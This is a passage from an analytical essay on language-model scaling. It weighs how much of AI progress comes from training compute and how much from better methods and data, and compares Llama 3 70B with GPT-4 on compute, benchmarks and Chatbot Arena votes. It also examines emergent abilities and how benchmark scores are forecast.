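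Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and repeat the analysis without Thompson's estimates. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds. The paper prints the total as 2.5, which doesn't match the scores. Compute still appears to explain about four fifths of the gain.

But this check has the same flaw. It puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which the formula gives if you count all 671 billion parameters over 14.8 trillion tokens. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, so the real figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times Llama 2 70B's. With the same β, compute then explains only about a quarter of the gain. A full correction would refit the equation with active parameters throughout, which might change β. Still, the conclusion that compute dominated depends a good deal on whether GPT-4.5 or DeepSeek-V3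 is used as the frontier model.

### How quickly a fixed ability becomes cheaper

Researchers can choose a level of ability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it, instead of asking what produced the best model. Mertens and colleagues did this for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute required fell from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a factor of 50. When small developers are included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

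That small amount of compute excludes the training of the larger model from which Minitron 4B was made. Nvidia removed parts of a model with 15 billion parameters, then distilled the original model into the smaller one. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2 took. The 50-fold fall in compute therefore applies only to a developer who already has the larger model.

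Researchers can estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls by drawing a line, at each of several ability levels, through the models that used the least training compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, ranked by an average of ten benchmarks, the median decline is 16-fold a year. Giving more weight to the levels with better data raises the figure to nearly 60-fold. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, although it wrote much longer answers.

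These lines follow the model trained with the least compute, so any model whose compute has been underestimated can easily distort the trend. An inefficient first model distorts it too. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a similar level about a week later. Anthropic had evidently been more efficient already, so the 13-fold difference doesn't reflect a week's progress. Some lines fall by as much as 30,000-fold a year, which Epoch AI calls "ludicrously fast".

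In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. They then drew lines through models of equal ability and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given ability fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but they considered this method unreliable.

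Their preferred approach measures how ability rises with compute within the Llama families, then attributes any further improvement to better methods. This partly answers Whitfill's objection, since models in one family share most of their methods. But it measures the effect of compute from only 12 models. They report estimates higher than those of the 2024 study, though broadly consistent with them.

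Anson Ho's best guess in 2026, including improvements in post-training, was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho has some doubt about this rate because it implies a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not radically different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements are both part of the explanation, but isn't sure they account for a gain that large.

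The cost of matching GPT-2, a much older model, fell more slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which matches it on the Core tests for $73. The essay suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning methods (5-fold), faster software (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold), but this split is a guess chosen to fit the total. Even if everything except hardware counts as progress in methods and data, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year.

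### Why the two questions have different answers

Mertens and colleagues used the same equation for both comparisons, but compute contributed +2.9 at the frontier and −1.4 at a fixed score. The sign differs because the comparisons hold different things constant. When compute falls and the score barely changes, compute's contribution is negative and the other terms must offset it. Compute therefore can't receive positive credit in a study of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed ability falls, however much it contributed to first reaching that ability.

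Unlike the leaders, developers who are catching up can also distil a stronger model or have it write training text, and they know in advance that the goal is achievable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the falling cost of running models of a given quality mainly to distillation of ever better large models. If a leading laboratory spends ten times more compute on a new model and others distil it cheaply, the leader's gain is credited to compute and the others' gain to better methods, even though the others' gain depended on the leader's.

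A fast rate of catching up therefore doesn't show how quickly the frontier would advance with the same compute. Compute's share of the credit depends heavily on which rate is used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency at the frontier improves threefold a year, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. At Ho's best guess of tenfold, its share falls to 41%, and across Ho's interval it ranges from 70% to 29%. Ho's estimate is partly based on catching up, so compute's true share at the frontier may be higher than the shares calculated from it.

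The largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased more than 50-fold over that period. On the ability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. OpenAI probably used about ten times as much training compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4, but less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

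Mertens and colleagues used data ending in March 2025, before GPT-5, and left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models used when answering. When they added those models back, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest contributor.

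## Reading a comparison between models of different sizes: Llama 3 70B and GPT-4

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that anyone could download. Within weeks, visitors to a public voting site liked its answers about as much as those of GPT-4 Turbo. This result doesn't show that size had stopped mattering. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters, some 26 times as many as Llama 3 70B, but the two models differed far less in training compute. The leaked parameter count was also for a different GPT-4 model from those in the voting.

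Both models are now outdated. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* page gives the model 122 points on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, and the best scores on that index have since risen by about 15 points a year. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one data centre could by then repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. The comparison is still useful because the mistakes people can make in reading it are also easy to make with newer models.

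### Which GPT-4, and which Llama 3

OpenAI released the original GPT-4 in March 2023. The voting results are for three later versions, usually called GPT-4 Turbo, that it released between November 2023 and April 2024. The leaks about GPT-4's size came earlier, in July 2023, so they don't show how large the Turbo models were. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 Turbo's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it inferred that figure from benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4.5, so the figure can't help explain those scores.

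The compute figure for Llama 3 70B can similarly leave out compute that contributed to the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports results for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, but calls the models Llama 3. By then Meta had finished a model with 405 billion parameters, which it used to improve the smaller ones during post-training. The large model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than the usual estimate for GPT-4, and the compute figure for the 70-billion-parameter model includes none of it. When the first Llama 3 70B came out in April, the large model was still training.

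### The gap in size and the gap in compute

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives neither the model's size nor its training compute, citing competition and safety, and OpenAI has never disclosed them. Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong reported in the newsletter SemiAnalysis (*GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, 2023) that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. Its speed supports this. They calculated that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second, because it would have to load every parameter from memory for each token, yet OpenAI was running GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips.

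Leaked details from the same month, together with outside estimates, give these figures for GPT-4:

| | Llama 3 70B (published) | GPT-4 of March 2023 (reported or estimated) | GPT-4 relative to Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 26× |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 270 billion | 3.9× |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 13 trillion | 0.9× |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3× |

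GPT-4 has 26 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but only 3.9 times as many active parameters. Llama 3 70B was trained on slightly more tokens, so GPT-4 used 3.3 times as much training compute.

The compute figure for Llama 3 70B is more reliable than the one for GPT-4. Meta published Llama's parameter and token counts, whereas Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from secondhand reports of how many chips OpenAI used and for how long. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, in which the true value should lie within a factor of 31 of the estimate nine times out of ten. Taken literally, that means GPT-4 could have used anywhere from a tenth to a hundred times as much compute as Llama 3 70B. The leaked counts of active parameters and tokens also give 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this supports the estimate only if the leaks and the hardware reports came from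 different people.

The method of estimation also affects the ratio. According to Meta's model card, training Llama 3 70B took 6.4 million chip-hours on H100s. If the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their capacity, which Epoch AI considers typical, they performed between 6.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimating both models from their hardware would therefore lower the ratio to between 1.8 and 3. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, so 3.3 is the better figure, but its decimal place means little.

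### What scale alone would predict

Suppose that Meta and OpenAI had used the same kind of text and equally good methods. The Chinchilla formula then gives an idea of how far apart the two models should be. With the constants refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling*, it reads

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and predicts these losses:

| | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 (270 billion active parameters) |
|---|---|---|
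| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Predicted loss | 1.930 | 1.901 |

GPT-4's predicted loss is 0.029 lower than Llama 3 70B's, entirely because GPT-4 has more active parameters. DeepMind's original unrounded constants make both losses about 0.08 lower but give nearly the same gap, 0.028. Training Llama 3 70B on more text could hardly have closed the gap, because the refitted formula gives a model with 70 billion parameters and unlimited text a loss of 1.899, barely better than GPT-4's.

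Meta accepted this limit on purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues' second method gives 1.7 trillion tokens as the optimal amount of training data for a model with 67 billion parameters, and Llama 3 70B was trained on nearly nine times as many. In its launch post, Meta (2024) acknowledged that larger models can match its small ones with less training compute, but preferred the small models because they cost less to run.

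By the formula, a model with the best proportions could have reached Llama 3 70B's predicted loss with 58% of the compute. GPT-4's reported proportions were already close to the best. The least compute that would produce the two predicted losses is therefore about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Llama 3 70B and 1.9 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. To match GPT-4, Meta's text and methods had to make up for this fivefold gap, which is larger than the 3.3-fold gap in compute actually used.

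These losses are illustrations, and nobody has published measured losses for both models on the same text. DeepMind's largest runs used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of Llama 3's total, and *Skaling* showed that the formula extrapolates poorly. The formula also describes dense models, so it doesn't settle whether to count all 1.8 trillion of GPT-4's parameters or only the active ones. Counting all of them would widen the predicted gap from 0.029 to 0.053, and the true gap could be anywhere between those values. The leaked token count includes repeated passes over the same text, which the formula treats as new text. The comparison also assumes that both companies used equally good text and methods, which is surely false, since Meta's model came out 13 months later.

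### Benchmark scores

The MMLU scores people usually compare, 82.0 for Llama 3 70B and 86.4 for GPT-4, come from different stages of training. Both models were given five sample questions with answers before each test question, but Meta's 82.0 is for the version after post-training, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-4 before post-training. Meta's base model scored 79.5, so the like-for-like gap is 6.9 points, compared with 4.4 between the usual scores.

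Four tests allow a comparison of the base models with the same number of sample questions:

| Test | Sample questions | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5 | 79.5 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 5 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 3 | 79.7 | 80.9 |

GPT-4 leads on all four. Each company ran its own tests, however, and the wording of the prompts may have differed.

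If the base models had scored equally, Meta's better training text and methods would have had the same effect as using 3.3 times as much compute, or about 5 times as much after allowing for Llama 3 70B's deliberately small size. Llama 3 70B scored lower than GPT-4, so the gain on these tests must have been smaller.

Other popular comparisons are less closely matched. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Llama 3 70B scored 81.7 and GPT-4 scored 67.0, but only Llama had been post-trained. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 93.0 and GPT-4 scored 92.0. Both models wrote out their reasoning, but Llama's prompt included eight sample problems and GPT-4's included five. OpenAI had also included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining text.

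*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares Llama 3.1 70B with the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, both after post-training. Llama leads on 10 of the 16 tests, including MATH (68.0 against 64.5), and trails on HumanEval (80.5 against 86.6). On MMLU, the leader depends on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo leads by 85.1 to 83.6 when the prompt includes five sample questions, but Llama leads by 86.0 to 85.4 when it includes none and the models reason before answering. A difference of one or two points on such a test is therefore too small to rank the models.

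### What voters preferred

On the voting site, Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?*, published in May 2024 by the research group behind the site, analyses Llama 3 70B's contests with five leading models:

| Opponent | Contests, without ties | Llama 3 70B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,328 | 51.3% |
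| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 349 | 50.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,620 | 50.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 881 | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1,437 | 47.7% |

With samples of this size, two equally popular models could easily land two or three points from 50%, so none of the five results shows a clear winner. Voters also called nearly a third of all the contests ties. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 is not among the opponents.

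Llama 3 did worse on harder prompts. LMSYS listed seven signs of a hard prompt, such as a need for specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many applied to each prompt. In 1,000 contests against the three top-ranked models, Llama 3's win rate fell from about 50% on the easiest prompts to about 40% on the hardest. It won around 60% of contests on open-ended creative requests, such as writing the first chapter of a novel, and did worst on closed technical tasks such as mathematics and translation.

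The overall win rate therefore depends on what visitors ask. LMSYS classed about 27% of prompts as hard. With that mix, a model that wins 40% of its contests on hard prompts and 53% on the rest would have an overall win rate of 49.5%, apparently level with its rivals. If the share of hard prompts doubled, its win rate would fall to 46%.

Tone may have helped Llama 3 a little. Its answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', and used more exclamation marks. These traits were more common in the contests it won, but the difference was small. Repeated prompts and unusually active voters had no significant effect.

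The votes show that Llama 3 70B satisfied the site's visitors about as well as the Turbo models did, but not that it was as good at mathematics or that a model could match the original GPT-4 at a twenty-sixth of its scale.

### Pairs that come closer to isolating a cause

Some other pairs of models have more in common than Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, and their sizes are all public. The last column gives the loss the refitted formula would predict if both models in a pair had equally good text and methods.

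| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.965 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.022 |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.930 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.930 |

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters and nearly the same architecture. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the base model's MMLU score rose from 69.7 to 79.5, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 65.7 to 81.3. Model size can't explain these gains, which Meta attributes mainly to better and more varied data and more training.

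Comparing the pair doesn't separate those two causes, because training on 7.5 times as many tokens also takes 7.5 times as much compute. The amount of text grew even more, to about nine times as much, because Llama 3's tokeniser fits an average of 3.94 characters of English into a token, up from 3.17. By the formula, the extra tokens alone would lower the loss by 0.034, which is more than the predicted gap between Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.

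Post-training can greatly exaggerate the improvement. The chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 52.9 on MMLU in Meta's tests, 17 points below its base model. Comparing the two chat versions therefore gives an improvement of 29 points, three times the difference between the base models.

Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of training compute but split it very differently between model size and training data. After post-training, the 8B model scored higher on all five tests in Meta's model card, including HumanEval (62.2 against 25.6). Before post-training, the 70B model scored higher on 10 of 11 tests, though often narrowly, as on MMLU (69.7 against 66.6). The popular claim that the new 8B model outperformed the old 70B one is therefore true of the chat versions but mostly false of the base models.

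Even so, trailing by only three points on MMLU is a good result for Llama 3 8B. With equally good text and methods, its loss should have been 0.057 higher, because it had far too few parameters for so much text. Better data is the most likely reason it came so close.

Falcon 180B differs from Llama 3 8B in almost everything. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. It had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B and used 5 times as much compute. On scale alone, it should have been as good as Llama 3 70B. Yet Llama 3 8B outperforms it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses this result in an argument against scaling, which a later section examines.

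Text and methods must therefore have outweighed a large disadvantage in scale, but we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered most. Llama 3 8B was trained on four times as many tokens as Falcon, with a different mix of text, a different tokeniser and more elaborate post-training. Falcon's developers had found it harder to improve test results by changing the architecture than by improving the data.

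Measuring the effect of architecture requires models with the same number of parameters and training tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares two models, each with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. Olmo 3 is an ordinary transformer, while Olmo Hybrid replaces some of the attention with recurrent layers. Olmo Hybrid scored 55.1 on a group of mathematics tests and 32.4 on coding tests, compared with 54.6 and 30.9 for Olmo 3. Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 67.2 and 46.2. Compared with Olmo 3, the change of architecture raised scores by about a point, while Qwen's far longer training and different data together raised them by 13 to 15 points.

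### Two pairs from 2026

DeepSeek's V4 models provide a much cleaner test of size than Llama 3 70B and GPT-4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a small model, V4-Flash, and a large one, V4-Pro, which the company trained on nearly the same number of tokens with closely related designs. It then gave both base models the same tests under identical settings:

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
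| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 55.2 |

V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much compute as the smaller model, slightly more than the estimated ratio between GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. It scored little more than a point higher on MMLU, where both models were already near the top, but 25 points higher on obscure facts. MMLU alone would therefore suggest that size hardly mattered. Stored parameters also increased 5.6-fold, so the gain in factual knowledge may owe as much to them as to the extra compute.

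V4-Flash also scores higher on MMLU than the original GPT-4, with roughly an eighth of GPT-4's estimated compute. On most of the same tests, it beats DeepSeek's older V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek credits architecture, data quality and training methods, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

In September 2026 the company released a successor, V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model is comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The total excludes 196 billion parameters in a separate memory module, and including them raises the fraction from a third to almost half. The active fraction varies with the task, because the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, about a sixth and a third of V4-Pro's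 49 billion.

V4.1-Flash also trained on 45 trillion tokens, over a third more than V4-Pro. If training used 16 billion parameters for every token, it took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 45% of V4-Pro's compute. That is still a large reduction in three months, but much smaller than the drop in active parameters would suggest. DeepSeek changed the architecture, improved the data and lengthened the training together, so we can't tell from these two models how much each change contributed.

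## Why benchmark scores do not track prediction error evenly

DeepSeek's V4-Pro barely beat the smaller V4-Flash on MMLU but was far ahead on questions about obscure facts. The same steady fall in loss can likewise produce a sudden jump in score, a gradual rise or no change, depending on the test's difficulty and scoring method.

### When one wrong token spoils the answer

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.90 gets the whole answer right with probability 0.90¹⁰, or 35%. If the probability per token rises to 0.98, the probability of a fully correct answer rises to 82%. The score more than doubles, although the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls only from 1 to 0.2.

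If a model gives each correct token probability p, its loss per token is L = −ln p, and its chance of getting all ten tokens of an answer right is p¹⁰ = e^(−10L). The loss halves with each row of this table. If the loss on these answers follows a power law with no floor, each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

| Loss per token | Probability of each right token | Wrong tokens per answer | Perfect answers |
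|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.449 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 0.670 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.819 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.2 | 78% |
| 0.0125 | 0.988 | 0.1 | 88% |

A developer who had tested only the first two models might conclude that scale does not improve performance on this task. After the error rate halves three more times, most answers are right, and further gains are smaller. The calculation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which isn't true of real models, but the pattern is similar.

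### Whether large models gain abilities suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. On MMLU, models from three families scored no better than chance with around 10 billion parameters, but clearly better than chance with 70 to 280 billion.

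One case bears directly on whether scale or architecture caused progress. GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed without that change, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

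Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower some of these thresholds. They also noticed that all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, the loss on the answers was already falling as small models grew, though their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that marking fully explained the jumps in scores, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't need a long, perfect answer.

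In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring was the main cause of apparent jumps in ability. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens needed correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. A test with 100 questions can't distinguish a success rate of 0.03% from zero, and when they generated more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got some of them right.

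Later research found jumps in benchmark performance that remain even with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. On all three measures, performance improved sharply only once pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

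Chance explains part of the uneven relationship between benchmark scores and prediction error. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, some models could add longer numbers than they had trained on and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could easily see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and call it a jump.

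Zhao and colleagues then reset the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and retrained 80 copies of each size on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The copies with half a billion parameters split into a group near 0% accuracy, which had not relearned how to give a valid answer, and a group at 25% or above. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters reached about 25% or more. The smaller models still formed two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method did not cause the split.

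*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced such jumps to particular parts of the network. The researchers studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, training each size with ten random seeds. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply as attention heads learned where to look for the token to copy. Larger models learned this earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. When the researchers took a model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns that up to 16 of its heads had just after the jump, it immediately gained most of the ability.

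The model size at which an ability appears can depend on architecture. On one artificial task, a network that mixes tokens without ordinary attention did about ten times better than a transformer at learning the required pattern.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, though the best evidence for real jumps comes from small or partly retrained models, because training a frontier model 80 times would be too expensive. Real jumps are compatible with smooth scaling laws because loss is an average over a vast range of text, so one newly learned skill barely changes it.

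### Forecasting scores

On a test with questions of varying difficulty, the average score usually follows an S-curve as compute grows. According to the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted to MMLU-Pro scores, ten times as much compute raises a score from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

Meta needed to predict scores before it paid for its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a forecast in two steps:

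1. Use small models, trained with up to 10²² FLOP, to find how the loss on a benchmark's correct answers falls as compute grows, and extend the line to the planned budget.
2. Fit an S-curve that converts this loss into accuracy, using the small models and the older, larger Llama 2 models.

For ARC-Challenge, the forecast was only slightly too low, although the final model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest small model. Converting loss to accuracy required less extrapolation, because the Llama 2 models already covered part of the range.

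At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss and predicted the score directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The ten-token example has the same form, because −ln Q is 10L in that case and L falls as a power law. For models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used in the fit, the average relative error was about 2%, compared with more than 6% for two-step forecasts. The two-step curves often fitted the existing runs better, but errors in predicting the loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

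The 2% figure matches the average for five multiple-choice tests. The direct method's error was 4.7% over all twelve tests and 13% on one coding test. The method needs models that already score clearly above chance, and the fitted curve applies only to one mixture of training text. Krajewski and colleagues trained some models on general web text alone, and these performed at chance on code and mathematics.

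Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong one 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong.

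Forecasting benchmark scores from a measure other than loss can help, but not reliably. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the loss-based forecast of a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was off by 13 percentage points, while a forecast based on a substitute measure was off by 2. On the easier version of the test, the loss-based forecast was nearly exact and the other was off by 5 points.

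### How often the forecasts fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

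The 39% figure depends on a fairly strict definition of predictable. Scores had to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so an S-curve with a steep middle counted as irregular. A forecaster who allows for S-curves might do better. But the results also depended on seemingly minor details. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave a clean trend in one group's experiments and an erratic one in another group's, which used fewer answer options.

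The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored higher for a given loss when loss was measured on web text, but the C4 models scored higher when the same models' loss was measured on program code, although no model's CoQA score had changed.

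Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about experiments that hold the training data fixed. They rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser. Lourie and colleagues also found that small models need far more tuning than researchers usually give them. They could not see a scaling law for loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, and the law became accurate only with 256.

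If the 2025 finding holds, a better architecture and a larger compute budget that reach the same loss produce the same abilities, so loss is a fair way to compare them. Better data can change which abilities come with a given loss. This weakens the case for comparing laboratories' models by loss, since each laboratory trains on its own data. The finding probably doesn't cover every ability. Allen-Zhu's linear models, for example, matched transformers on standard benchmarks but not at looking up facts.

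### How an easy test hides a difference in scale

Suppose one model has three times another's odds of solving any given question. If the weaker model scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a harder one, the stronger model scores 96% and 67%. The slope that Mertens and colleagues found implies that tripling the odds takes about 25 times as much compute, so the same increase in scale adds 6 points on the easy test and 27 on the harder one. DeepSeek's V4 models show a milder version of this pattern, with a wider gap on MMLU-Pro than on the easier MMLU.

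Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores on two mathematics tests for leading models of 2025. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a school competition, while FrontierMath is much harder. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 84% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini (high) | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 87% | 25% |

GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, ties with the full model on the competition questions when given more reasoning, but falls behind on FrontierMath. Grok 4 scores 84% on the competition questions, 3 points behind GPT-5, but its 12% on FrontierMath is half of GPT-5's score. The ceiling on the easier test can't explain all of that difference. A score of 12% is about as close to the floor as 84% is to the ceiling, so if the two tests had equally steep S-curves, GPT-5's lead on the competition questions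 would predict a score of about 15% on FrontierMath. The rest may come from chance, or from GPT-5 being especially good at FrontierMath's kind of problem.

A test that is too hard also hides differences between models. The original GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, for example, both score 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that, for a fixed number of questions, questions of similar difficulty separate models well only within a narrow range of ability, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but give noisier results at each level.

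Ceilings also distort compute-equivalent gains calculated from scores. Given the slope for MMLU-Pro, a rise from 50% to 51% is equivalent to using 12% more compute, but a rise from 98% to 99% is equivalent to multiplying compute by nearly eight. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore create or erase a large apparent efficiency gain.

### Putting many tests on one scale

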